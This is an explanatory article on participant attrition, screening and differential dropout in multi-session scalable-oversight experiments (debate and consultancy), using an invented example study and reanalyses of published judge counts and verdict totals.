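# Attrition and Differential Dropout in Multi-Session Studies of Human Oversight of AI

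## What is a multi-session oversight study, and how do people drop out of one?

A multi-session oversight study is an experiment in which the same people, called judges, return for several scheduled sessions, often over weeks or months, to decide whether an AI system's answers are correct. Sometimes a human expert stands in for the AI. The researchers score every verdict against an answer they already trust. The aim is to learn how well people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

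Some judges never turn up, some stop partway, and some skip a week and come back. Attrition is the resulting loss of outcome data. It has long been a problem in medical trials and long-running surveys, and it is especially troublesome in oversight studies because accuracy depends heavily on who is judging. If the judges change, measured accuracy can change even when the oversight method stays the same.

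### Putting the less informed person in charge

People supervise today's AI systems largely by reading and rating their outputs, which works as long as they can tell a good answer from a bad one. Scalable oversight means supervision that would keep working past that point. It is hard to study directly because researchers can't check a supervisor's judgments if nobody can tell which answer is right.

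In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way round this called "sandwiching". Researchers pick a task at which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. They then look for ways to help the less capable group reach the judgements of the more capable one. In the standard example, people with no medical training try to get reliable medical advice from a language model without consulting a doctor or a textbook, and doctors then grade the result.

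Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned the proposal into an experiment with three roles: non-experts who mean well but lack some skill or knowledge, a model that has most of it but may not use it reliably, and experts who take part only at the end, to evaluate. To simplify the experiment, they used the published answer keys of multiple-choice tests in place of the experts. Debate experiments commonly do the same, though some recent work keeps the expert. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the non-expert wants a piece of software but cannot fully specify or check it, and the expert evaluator takes no part in producing it.

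Researchers must limit what the judge knows in a controlled way. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes with a story of about 5,000 words. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judge and let the experts reveal short quotations from it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few members of the public know about.

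These experiments often use two formats, debate and consultancy. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two experts argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Each expert is meant to expose the other's false claims. In consultancy, a single expert argues for a single answer, which may be wrong. Michael and colleagues used consultancy as the baseline for debate and had the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would be right only half the time. They meant it as a worst case of the usual practice of training models on human ratings, where one person evaluates one system and nobody else is there to contradict it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) says such baselines can induce automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine.

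### Why one sitting is rarely enough

Researchers can run an oversight study in a single session. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, each participant evaluates only one debate, so there is no later session to miss. This design works well for studying first reactions but poorly for other questions.

Training is one reason these studies take time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave their judges a week of 24 practice questions, with the correct answers shown afterwards. The judges then spent a second week on 24 harder questions, without being shown the answers, before the main work began.

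Questions are also harder to reuse with people than with a language model, which can judge the same question a hundred times with no memory of earlier attempts. Someone who has judged one question about a story already knows something about the next, so Michael and colleagues let each participant judge only one question per story. Khan and colleagues applied the same rule and had 200 usable questions left for all their experiments with people. They released these questions in batches, and the main batch held 47 questions per judge and ran for four weeks. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges took about 11 minutes over each debate. At that pace, 47 judgements would take more than eight hours of close reading, which few people could do well in a day.

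Good judges also make few errors. A judge who is wrong 10% of the time makes about five mistakes in fifty judgements, which is little evidence about why judges fail. To distinguish a format with a 10% error rate from one with a 15% error rate, researchers need several hundred judgements under each.

Finally, judges learn during a study. Professional supervisors would have practice, so first-day scores may be a poor guide to how they would perform. Michael and colleagues wanted practised judges, so they revealed the correct answer after every debate and held regular meetings to go over the mistakes. Khan and colleagues wanted to keep learning out of their results, so they gave no feedback after training. Either way, the researchers need the same person late in the study as well as early. The order of work can make dropout more damaging. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people finished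 100 questions with the model's help before starting any without it, so anyone who had stopped halfway would have left no unassisted answers.

### Sixty applicants and six sessions

The following study and its numbers are invented. A team wants to know whether judges do better with debate or with consultancy. Sixty people apply, and each has to pass a qualification made up of a reading test and a dozen practice questions. Five never finish it, and the team turns away nine who score below the cut-off. That leaves 46 people for 40 places. Four decline when they learn that the work lasts six weeks, 40 accept, and two go on a waiting list.

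The team then randomly assigns 20 judges to debate and 20 to consultancy. Each judge is supposed to attend one session a week and answer eight new questions in each, 48 in all.

Three people, the no-shows, never attend a session. During the second session, one judge closes the browser after five questions and stops answering emails. This leaves four empty places, three of them in consultancy. The team assigns both people on the waiting list to consultancy, starting with session three. After session three, four judges write to withdraw. Two others miss session four, one through illness and one on holiday, and return for session five. The team then checks the timing logs and finds that two judges have been submitting verdicts faster than anyone could read the transcripts. It removes both judges and deletes their answers.

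| What happens after the draw | Debate | Consultancy | Judgements each person has supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting group | 20 | 20 | |
| No-show | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Quits during session two | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Withdraws after session three | 1 | 3 | 24 |
| Misses session four, then returns | 2 | 0 | 40 by the end |
| Removal by the team after session five | 1 | 1 | 40, all deleted |
| Replacement from session three | 0 | 2 | 32 by the end |
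| Present at session six | 17 | 15, of whom 13 drew lots | |

A write-up could truthfully report that 32 judges completed the study without mentioning that 60 people applied, that 40 drew lots, or that only 30 of those 40 stayed to the end.

### Four things that look alike in the data

The no-shows, the judge who quit mid-session and the four who withdrew all count as attrition. So do the two who finished the study but missed a week, because they never made that week's eight judgements. No-shows are the easiest to forget because they have no row in the data file.

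Screening is the removal of participants by the researchers. In the invented study it happened at the qualification and again after session five. Real teams screen at different points and for different reasons. Bowman and colleagues set aside people who did far better than the rest without help, because a sandwiching experiment needs judges who lack something the model can supply. Khan and colleagues filtered their judges after training, by how far they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. They avoided filtering on accuracy because that would have meant consulting the answer key. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* picked its debate judges from people who had already done consultancy, favouring thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) screened after all the work was over, excluding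 people who failed a comprehension check on the story or read the dialogue at more than 400 words per minute. Bowman's rule removes the strongest participants, while the others are mostly aimed at the weakest.

The distinction between leaving and being removed is sometimes unclear. A judge who gets a warning about speed on Monday and withdraws on Tuesday has formally left by choice, though the warning may have prompted the decision.

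Non-compliance leaves no gap in the data. Suppose a consultancy judge finds each story online and reads it before answering, which would be possible with the stories Michael and colleagues used, since they came from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. That judge attends all six sessions and supplies 48 verdicts, but none of them shows what consultancy can do for someone who has not read the story. A similar problem arises when a debate judge reads only one side's arguments. Whether to include such people in the results is a separate decision from how to handle people who left. Intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, is one way to handle both.

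Judges can contribute unequal numbers of judgements even when nobody leaves and everybody follows the rules. Suppose the team had offered four optional extra questions at the end of each session. A judge who answered them every week would finish with 72 judgements, while someone who withdrew after session three would have 24. If the team pools all the judgements and takes the percentage correct, the first judge counts three times as much as the second. If it averages the judges' individual percentages instead, the two count equally. Something like this happens in real studies with flexible hours. Participants in the experiment by Michael and colleagues could log in whenever they liked, and some worked much faster than others.

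### Losses before the draw and after it

In the invented study, 18 applicants dropped out before random assignment. The ten judges who permanently dropped out afterwards are a greater concern.

The early losses narrow the group that the results describe. If the nine people who failed the qualification were slow readers, the study provides little evidence about how well debate works for slow readers. But those nine left before the remaining 40 were randomly assigned to the two formats, so the groups initially differed only by chance in reading skill, patience and unmeasured traits. A difference in accuracy between the groups would therefore be a fair comparison of the formats for people like those who qualified.

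The later losses can undo the balance created by random assignment. Suppose consultancy is the more tiring format and its weaker readers drop out, while those in debate stay. By session six, the team is no longer comparing the groups that random assignment produced. Statisticians call it differential attrition when the number or kind of people lost differs between conditions. The two replacements fill two of the empty places but don't restore the balance, because they weren't randomly assigned, both joined the same format, and they started two weeks after everyone else.

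Strictly, the dividing line is the point at which the format could begin to influence who leaves, which may come after the draw. If the three no-shows never learned which format they had drawn, they cannot have stayed away because of it, and the split of one against two is luck. Removal, however, can depend on the format even when the team applies the same speed rule to everyone. If consultancy transcripts are duller, more judges will skim them, and the rule will remove more people from that format.

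Khan and colleagues had every judge work under all the formats and rotated which questions went with which format. A person who leaves such a study leaves every format at once, so dropout distorts the comparison between formats less than it would if each judge used only one. Overall accuracy still depends on who stayed.

### Whose accuracy?

Whether the invented team has a problem depends on what it wanted to know. Statisticians call the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate its estimand, and a proper statement of one specifies for whom and under what conditions. "Judge accuracy in debate" is too vague to be an estimand. It could mean the accuracy at session six of all 20 people assigned to debate, had every one of them stayed. It could also mean the accuracy of the 17 who were still there, or of anyone who can pass the qualification. Or it could mean the average accuracy across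 all judgements, which would give the enthusiast triple weight.

These numbers can differ, and the right one depends on the use. A company that expects to lose some of its reviewers and rely on the rest may reasonably care about the figure for the 17. Someone asking whether ordinary people could supervise AI through debate wants a figure closer to that for the original 60 applicants, most of whom the team turned away, lost, or put in the other format. The team therefore has to decide which judges' accuracy it is trying to estimate before it can say how much the missing judgements matter.

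## What do published oversight experiments reveal about who stayed?

Unlike the invented study, which gave a date for every departure and a reason for most, published oversight experiments rarely report when or why judges left. They do usually state how many people the researchers hired and how many verdicts they collected, so a reader can calculate part of the flow of judges through the study. Some of what follows is inferred this way.

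The AI in the experiments from 2022 to 2024 is now outdated. The strongest debater in any of them was GPT-4-Turbo, and two of them relied mainly on people to write the arguments. The choice of judges is less dated, since they were freelancers, students and online workers, and later studies have recruited similar people.

### From 144 applicants to perhaps 13 judges

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid writers to rebut existing arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about a story. Judges could look at the story for a few minutes, and they did about as well whether or not they also saw the arguments and rebuttals.

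The team recruited its judges on Upwork, a freelancing site. An earlier experiment had used Mechanical Turk, a site for short paid tasks, and the team switched partly because it wanted people who would finish a whole batch of work. Concern about dropout had therefore influenced who was in the pool before anyone applied.

Each of the 144 applicants wrote a short paragraph on whether logic or evidence is more helpful in assessing an argument, and a persuasive story about a favourite fruit. The team rated 56 as strong hires and took 32, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers to programmers and doctors. All 32 judged a pilot round. The team then kept the 16 who had done best once they could see the story. It used only those 16 judges' reading times to set a limit of five minutes per judgement in the main experiment.

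The main experiment therefore began with one applicant in nine. Parrish and colleagues do not report how many of the 16 finished, but they do report a result of F(1,12) = 13.2 from a repeated-measures analysis of variance, a test that compares the same judges' answers under different conditions. When each condition has two versions and every judge works under both, the second number in the brackets is normally one less than the number of judges. This suggests that the analysis included 13 judges, three fewer than the team had kept.

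Even if three of the 16 judges were missing from the test, that doesn't show that they left the study. The test compared eight combinations of conditions, and the usual version drops anyone who lacks data for even one. The work came in two rounds with different bonus rules, so a judge who finished the first round but skipped the second would have lacked data for half the combinations. The team may also have excluded someone for a reason it did not mention. The three would be nearly a fifth of the judges, and a reader can't tell whether they were the weakest or the busiest.

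### A roster that changed over seven months

Michael and colleagues worked with 19 people between February and August 2023. Twelve were undergraduates from the New York University debate team, one was a master's student, and six were members of the research team. All 19 both argued and judged. The six researchers had a reason to stay that no hired judge has, because the study was their own.

The team doesn't describe anyone as having dropped out, but it says it hired different people over the spring and summer as their availability changed, which amounts to attrition with replacement. The timing matters because the formats started at different times. The team developed consultancy only in June and added AI debaters to its platform in July, so anyone who left in May had judged only human debates.

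The results cover 154 human debates, 96 human consultancies, 87 AI debates and 76 AI consultancies. The groups of judges for these four sets overlapped, but the team doesn't report how many judges were in each group or when people joined and left. Readers might be able to recover some of this from the dataset the team released.

Individual judges mattered a lot in a group this small. Overall accuracy in human debates was 84%, but it falls to just under 80% without the two best judges, who were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them. This comparison slightly overstates the risk of losing two judges, because it picks the top two after seeing their scores, and some of their success was probably luck. Still, the main result could have moved by several points if those two students had been unavailable that spring.

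The researchers knew that the mix of judges had changed, and an appendix contains what they call partial controls. The main one is a statistical model in which the chance of a correct verdict depends on the format, on the judge's general skill, and on that judge's particular skill with the format:

log-odds of a correct verdict = baseline + format effect + judge effect + judge-by-format effect

On the log-odds scale, which rewrites probabilities so that such effects can be added together, the estimated effect of human consultancy relative to human debate was −0.7 (p = 0.0487). By these estimates, a judge of average skill would be right about 86% of the time in debate and 75% in consultancy, compared with unadjusted figures of 84% and 74% (p = 0.04). Differences in skill between the judges in the two formats therefore don't seem to explain debate's advantage, though the statistical evidence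 for that advantage was not strong in either analysis. A second check found few signs that the choice of story or question had decided the outcomes.

"Partial" is a fair description, because the model treats each judge's skill as a random draw, which assumes that skill was unrelated to which formats a judge was around for. If the better judges left before June, that assumption fails. The model also has no term for the debaters, who changed as well, or for the date, which matters because the longest-serving judges had practised on debates for months before consultancy began.

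### Counting verdicts when nobody has counted judges

Khan and colleagues hired 30 workers through Pareto, a platform that recruits by referral, and kept 21 after the training and filtering weeks. They removed the quarter of workers with the lowest agreement, plus anyone whose explanations they had rated as low quality. A quarter of 30 is seven or eight people, so if all 30 were still working at the end of the filtering week, the second rule removed only one or two more. The researchers don't mention anyone leaving before then, but they don't rule it out.

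After the filtering, the researchers compared the workers' agreement scores with their accuracy and found that both ranked the workers in much the same order. The filtering had therefore left nearly the same pool as selecting on accuracy would have.

The 21 judges are easier to trace after that point, because the team lists the number of questions and verdicts for each of its ten experiments. It assigned all 21 judges to every experiment, so the number of verdicts can be at most 21 times the number of questions.

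| Experiment and start date | Questions | Possible verdicts from 21 judges | Verdicts collected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9 November 2023 | 32 | 672 | 567 | 84% |
| 2, 15 November | 16 | 336 | 152 | 45% |
| 3, 16 November | 16 | 336 | 170 | 51% |
| 4, 24 November | 16 | 336 | 336 | 100% |
| 5, 30 November | 32 | 672 | 578 | 86% |
| 6, 7 December | 16 | 336 | 318 | 95% |
| 7, 12 December | 16 | 336 | 241 | 72% |
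| 8, 20 December (main test) | 47 | 987 | 953 | 97% |
| 9, 10 January 2024 | 24 | 504 | 480 | 95% |
| 10, 12 January | 32 | 672 | 519 | 77% |

The share of possible verdicts collected rises and falls across the experiments, whereas steady dropout would make it keep falling. Experiments 2 and 3 began a day apart and each collected about half the possible verdicts, so the team may have cut them short or divided the judges between them. Experiment 4 then produced exactly 336 verdicts, the number expected if all 21 judges answered every question, so the judges had evidently not left the study.

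In the main test, 34 of 987 verdicts are missing, or 3.4%. That is too few to change overall accuracy by more than a few points, whichever judges failed to supply them. One judge may have left partway through the main test and not come back. Twenty judges who answered all 47 questions, plus one who stopped after 13, would supply the 953 verdicts collected. The next experiment collected 480, which is what 20 judges would produce by answering all 24 questions. Many other patterns would give the same totals, and a one-line statement from the researchers would have shown which one occurred.

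Judges who don't answer a survey have not necessarily dropped out. According to the same appendix, 16 of the 21 judges in experiment 4 filled in a feedback form sent afterward. No verdicts are missing from that experiment, so the other five presumably kept judging and chose not to fill in the form. Parrish and colleagues received survey replies from 28 of their 32 judges after their pilot, but this is poor evidence that the other four had quit.

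Researchers at New York University later hired five of Khan's judges for two pilots in which people who couldn't program judged AI arguments about what a piece of code would output. Each person judged four debates or consultancies in each pilot. The totals are exactly what five people would produce, so they show no sign of attrition. But these judges were far from newcomers. They had come in by referral, had probably passed the filter, and had then accepted another job of the same kind. It is unclear whether anyone else turned the job down. The team dropped the project because the models argued too badly for wrong answers, which was unrelated to attrition.

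### The same number of sessions from fewer people

By 2025 researchers were drawing judges from much larger pools. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the team surveyed 650 people through Prolific, a site that recruits paid research participants, to find judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 who would then assess factual claims on the subject. It shortlisted 158 people for clear and consistent answers and for demographic balance, then chose 68, half from each group, after checking how long they had taken and how thorough they had been. Much of this narrowing selected for particular beliefs, so the 582 people who weren't chosen weren't all weak candidates.

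The 68 judges completed the consultancy phase first, and the team picked 51 of them for the debate phase. Each phase yielded 448 usable sessions, so the published averages of 6.6 consultancy tasks and 8.8 debate tasks per judge are 448 divided by 68 and by 51. The matching totals suggest that the team may have aimed for a fixed number of sessions, in which case each judge in the smaller debate group had to do more.

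Debate and consultancy are hard to compare cleanly because the debate judges were the ones the team had liked best. Judges were right 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. They also gave an answer before the AI argued anything, and those first answers were right 63.2% of the time in the debate phase and 61.4% in the consultancy phase. The selected judges started only 1.8 points ahead, so better prior knowledge can't account for much of the ten-point gap.

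This check is weaker than it looks, because the team chose people for how they engaged and reasoned, and those qualities are more likely to show in how a judge handles an argument than in a first guess about a virus. The published comparison uses all 68 people for consultancy. A better one would exclude the 17 who did not judge debates and compare the other 51 judges' debates with their own earlier consultancies. Practice would still favour debate, because it came second, but the selection problem would mostly disappear.

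The team describes choosing 51 judges, which implies that it passed over the other 17, but some of them may already have lost interest. The discarded sessions are similarly ambiguous. The team removed consultancy sessions that were incomplete or suspiciously short, and doesn't report how many of each there were. Without those records, readers can't distinguish judges who gave up in the middle of a session from those who clicked through without reading.

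### Newer studies that count their losses

A few recent studies report more about attrition. *Confirmation bias* describes a plan to recruit 70 people in a first wave and 36 in a second. Attrition left 67 completions in the first wave, so the researchers recruited 39 people in the second and reached the planned total of 106. The final total alone doesn't show that anyone left. The team had changed the incentives by the second wave, so the three extra people were not quite equivalent replacements.

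Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, reports a far heavier loss. People started 315 judging sessions and completed 76 (24%). Judges read pairs of short opinion pieces and picked the one they thought a human had written, though both writers had used a chatbot. The study was not strictly an oversight experiment, and each judge needed only one sitting.

Tabach kept the answers from unfinished sessions, reasoning that each comparison is usable on its own. The analysis covers 1,999 comparisons from 251 judges, about eight each. Keeping them seems better than discarding three-quarters of the sessions, but it gives more weight to people who kept going. The main test also treats every comparison as independent, so ten answers from one person count the same as ten answers from ten people.

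In the same study, Tabach alternated writers between two groups, one of which received a warning about AI-detection software. The final sample had 12 warned writers and nine unwarned ones. Because the groups started almost equal, the imbalance must have arisen after assignment, through unfinished sessions or the removal of test runs. With 21 people, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The fullest account of dropout comes from a study outside oversight research, *Tailored to you* (2026), which followed people through five sessions with personalised language models. Of the 1,381 people who completed the intake survey, the researchers excluded 82 for inattention before the first session, 152 never started that session, and 40 started it but didn't finish. Of the 1,107 who finished it, 999 completed all five sessions.

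The researchers calculate a dropout rate of 9.75% from these numbers, counting from the end of session one. If we count from the intake survey, 28% of people are missing by the end. Neither figure separates people who gave up from people who forgot, because the researchers excluded anyone who missed a session's deadline. They found no significant difference in attrition rates across their three conditions (p = 0.22), but that test can't show whether the same kinds of people left each condition.

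None of the debate experiments provides a comparable account, although their teams must have had most of the information, because a platform that assigns questions to named judges records who answered what and when.

### Is it a fault to remove weak judges?

Researchers removed most of the judges missing from the debate results. Parrish and colleagues removed 16 after the pilot, and perhaps three more dropped out later. Khan and colleagues removed nine, and perhaps one dropped out.

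There is a good case for screening judges and removing careless ones. Any organisation that depended on people to check AI outputs would do the same with its applicants and staff. If the aim is to learn how well such a workforce could do, a study with unselected judges would underestimate it.

Careless judges also make the difference between formats look smaller. Someone who guesses between two answers is right half the time in any format, such as debate or consultancy. If a fifth of the judges are guessing, a true difference of ten points between two formats will look like eight. Removing them brings the measured difference closer to the one among attentive judges.

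The selection rule affects who stays. Parrish and colleagues selected on accuracy, which requires an answer key. An employer could do the same with questions whose answers are already known, but the people who pass might not be the best at harder ones. Khan's agreement rule needs no key, so it could be used even where nobody knows the answers, but it penalizes a judge who sees through a lie that fools everyone else. That can't have happened often in Khan's pool, given how closely agreement tracked accuracy. On questions where most judges are fooled, though, the same rule could remove the best people.

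Because the judges were selected, the results hold only for people like those who passed the filter. Khan's 21 judges were right in 88% of debates. Suppose the nine who failed would have been right in 75%. All 30 would then have been right in about 84%, which is the relevant figure for a company that takes whoever the platform sends.

Selection can also make a method look less useful than it is. Parrish and colleagues found that arguments did not help judges, but they had kept the judges who did best with the story in front of them, who may have needed arguments least. The 16 who left after the pilot might have benefited, but the main experiment can't show whether they would have.

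Removing weak judges is acceptable in itself, but not between two formats that the researchers then compare, as happened in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Including the selection scores in the final result would also be a mistake, since some high scorers were merely lucky and will do worse next time. Parrish and Khan both avoided this by testing the chosen judges on new work. A team that removes people should also report how many it removed and how many left on their own, but none of the four debate experiments does this fully.

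| Study | Recruited | Screened out | Dropped out | Analysed | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | 32, from 144 applicants | 16 after the pilot | Perhaps 3 (inferred) | Probably 13 judges (inferred) | Whether anyone left the main experiment |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 over seven months | None mentioned | Unknown; the roster changed | 413 debates and consultancies | Joining and leaving dates; number of judges in each format |
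| Khan and colleagues | 30 | 9 after the filtering week | Perhaps 1 (inferred) | 21 judges, 953 verdicts in the main test | Who failed to supply the 34 missing verdicts, and why |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 68, from 650 people surveyed | 17 between consultancy and debate | Unknown | 68 judges in consultancy, 51 in debate; 448 sessions each | Number of discarded sessions; whether any of the 17 had already quit |

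## Which judges leave, and why?

Weaker judges may choose to leave because they find the work hard, do badly and get discouraged. Their departure makes an oversight method look better than it is. But skilled judges often have better things to do, and losing them makes the method look worse than it is.

Selective retention occurs when staying in a study is related to skill or to another trait that affects the outcome. It can't be detected from the number of dropouts alone, because a study could lose half its judges for reasons unrelated to skill and keep the same average skill, or lose far fewer and end up with a better or worse group.

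None of the debate experiments compares the earlier scores of judges who left with those of judges who stayed, and the experiments are too small for the comparison to settle much. In the invented study of 40 judges, four people withdrew after session three and 32 continued, each having given 24 verdicts. If judges' true accuracy averages 80% with a standard deviation of eight points, the team would need a gap of about 12 points between leavers and stayers to rule out chance at the usual 95% level. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the incentives that judges face and from larger studies of other kinds of work.

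### What a wrong answer costs

Pay tied to accuracy gives weak judges an obvious reason to leave. Parrish and colleagues paid a bonus on every verdict. Judges moved a slider towards one of two answers, choosing one of three levels of confidence, or left it in the middle to abstain. Under the first of the team's two schedules, a fully confident verdict earned 60 cents if it was right and lost 60 cents if it was wrong. An abstention earned 15 cents. For a judge who is always fully confident and is right with probability p, the expected bonus over 200 verdicts is

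200 × [0.60p − 0.60(1 − p)] = 240p − 120 dollars

This comes to nothing at 50% accuracy and $60 at 75%. The team calculated the expected bonus for more cautious strategies too.

| Strategy over 200 verdicts | 50% accuracy | 60% | 70% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always abstain | $30 | $30 | $30 | $30 |
| Always slightly confident | $25 | $32 | $39 | $42.50 |
| Always moderately confident | $15 | $30 | $45 | $52.50 |
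| Always completely confident | $0 | $24 | $48 | $60 |

The pay and feedback could plausibly have pushed weak judges out. In the main experiment, the team told judges what they had earned on each question after their second judgement on it, and sent them their overall accuracy before the next round. Earnings would have built up for a judge who was right three times in four, but gains and losses would have cancelled out for one who guessed confidently, and the freelancing site had many other jobs to take instead.

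A guesser who knew the payment schedule could abstain every time and still collect $30. That might keep some weak judges in the study, but it would yield no useful verdicts. Judges may be reluctant to abstain, however. After the pilot, several told the team that they avoided it because they disliked looking indecisive or thought the job was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. The schedule therefore lowers pay for overconfident judges as well as weak ones. If two judges are both right 60% of the time, one who is always slightly confident will earn $32 on average, while one who is always certain will earn $24.

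The team later changed the amounts to encourage abstention, which also shrank the reward for skill. If each sticks to the best of these strategies, a judge with 90% accuracy would earn on average $58.50 more than a judge with 65% accuracy under the first schedule, and $30 more under the second. If the bonus was driving weak judges away, it should have done so less after the change.

The paper does not show that the bonus scheme drove anyone away. The team had already narrowed the pool to the better-performing half of the judges, and no judge ended up with a negative bonus. Across the conditions of the main experiment, judges gave between 3.5 and 4.9 right answers for every wrong one, so the average judge was well above the accuracy at which the bonus disappears.

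Flat pay removes this pressure but can create another. If a study pays $5 per verdict, a judge who spends ten minutes on each debate earns $30 an hour, while one who spends twenty minutes checking every quotation earns $15. The slower judge is probably more accurate and has more reason to look for other work. Hourly pay would avoid this problem, as long as the researchers could tell careful reading from idle time.

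Some studies mix the two kinds of pay. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) describes a season in which 547 online workers predicted world events for $20 per weekly session. Those who took part often enough could also win accuracy prizes of $50 to $200 at the midpoint and end of the season. Prizes like these give forecasters who know they are good a reason to stay until the payout. Partway through the season, the researchers also removed people whose written justifications were poor, so a stronger group at the end would not have been evidence that the prizes worked.

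### Bad scores and hard work

Low scores can discourage people even when no money depends on them, but they can also prompt people to try harder, so the prediction that weak judges leave is less firm here than it is for pay. In the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community, members saw their own accuracy beside the scores of the best 10% in their experimental condition. They received $150 for the first year if they answered enough questions, regardless of accuracy. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports 7% attrition that year, so the leaderboards can't have driven many people away. However, these forecasters were unusually committed, since each had a degree and had completed about two hours of tests to join. People with less invested might react differently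 to ranking near the bottom.

There is better evidence that demanding conditions lose more people. In *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023), 3.98% of participants dropped out when they had only a probability problem to solve, compared with 7.18% when they also had a second task. *The Online Laboratory* (2010) explains that this matters more online than in a physical laboratory because people can easily try out an experiment, see what their condition involves and close the window.

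*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) shows the same thing in a task much closer to oversight, rating claims. The researchers randomly assigned 840 people to five conditions. Of these, 91 quit, 74 of them on the briefing pages, before rating any claims. Two conditions that taught strategies lost 25 and 17 people at that stage, while the other three lost 10 or 11 each. The researchers suspect that those who finished the strategy conditions were more patient or motivated than the rest. They could hardly check this, because 86 of the 91 had withdrawn through Prolific, which hides the demographic details of people who withdraw.

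Judges who left on the briefing pages can't have been reacting to poor scores, because they hadn't judged anything yet. Their leaving may still make the remaining group slightly better, since patience probably helps a judge.

Difficulty drives out judges who can't do the task, but weeks of hard reading could drive out those who take it seriously, because they tire the most. A judge who skims each transcript and picks a side won't get tired and may stay to the end, while a conscientious one may decide after three weeks that the job is taking up too many evenings.

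AI assistance makes attrition harder to interpret because it hides difficulty from people who would otherwise notice it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave 354 people fraction problems and let about half use GPT-5 on the first twelve. They then excluded anyone who had failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the twelve. This cut the unaided group from 163 to 120 but the AI group only from 191 to 185, presumably because people in the AI group who could not do fractions had copied GPT-5's answers. On three final problems without AI, the AI group solved 57% and the unaided group 74%.

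Some of that gap may have arisen because the rule failed to remove weaker people from the AI group. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues first tested everyone without help and based the exclusions on that test. They removed similar shares of both groups, and the gap narrowed to 71% against 77%. The experiments differed in other ways, so the change in exclusions may not explain all of the narrowing.

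The researchers removed these judges, but the same thing could happen with judges who quit. A weak judge working alone soon finds the work too hard, but with a fluent assistant it feels manageable, whether or not the verdicts are right. An oversight method that makes judging feel easy may therefore retain weak judges who would quit under a harder one.

### Busy weeks and better offers

Many judges leave for reasons that have little to do with the task. AI Impacts, a research group that has reviewed the Good Judgment Project's results, presumes that some forecasters cut back because of fatigue or changes in their lives. Illness and house moves should affect good and bad judges about equally, but fixed session times exclude people with busy schedules, who may be the most capable recruits in a study of lawyers and teachers.

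Strong judges are more likely than weaker ones to leave for better-paid work. A freelancer who reads closely and writes clear explanations can sell those skills elsewhere, and the longer a study runs, the more offers they will get. None of the oversight experiments measures this. The best-documented case of a study losing the participants its researchers most wanted comes from software development, where a pay cut contributed to the losses.

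### The developers who would not work without AI

In 2025, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, published an experiment in which experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). It began a second experiment with newer tools that August, but announced in February 2026 that it did not trust the second experiment's results.

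*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains what went wrong in an experiment where 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, worked on more than 800 tasks in their own projects. The developers described each task in advance, and the researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for it. Pay had fallen from $150 an hour to $50.

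Random assignment protected the comparison only for tasks that developers both entered into the experiment and finished. More developers than before declined to take part, because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% told the team that they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another complained that "my head's going to explode" from too much work "the old fashioned way". Some developers were also less likely to finish a task after learning that they could not use AI on it, and one finished none of their tasks assigned to be done without AI.

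Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

METR's February 2026 report gives two main reasons to think these figures are too low. The developers who refused to take part were those who expected the most from AI, and participants held back the tasks on which they expected it to save the most time. These were tasks like one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without, a saving of 90%. METR adds that the problem seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, and that its timings are unreliable for people who run several AI agents at once.

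Nobody knows how much AI would have sped up the missing developers and tasks. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) made a rough estimate from the published data. The overall speed-up was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. If half the tasks and developers were missing and resembled the high end of those observed, the true speed-up would be about 20%. TFD chose values on the high side and warns that no such calculation can correct for people who supplied no data.

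The pay cut makes the cause harder to identify, because someone who would code by hand for $150 an hour may well refuse to do it for $50. Expectations of AI rose at the same time as pay fell, so METR relied on interviews and surveys to judge their effects. It thinks higher expectations were the main reason and lower pay a contributing one. In a later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave every participant the same task and one of two AI models, so nobody had to work without AI.

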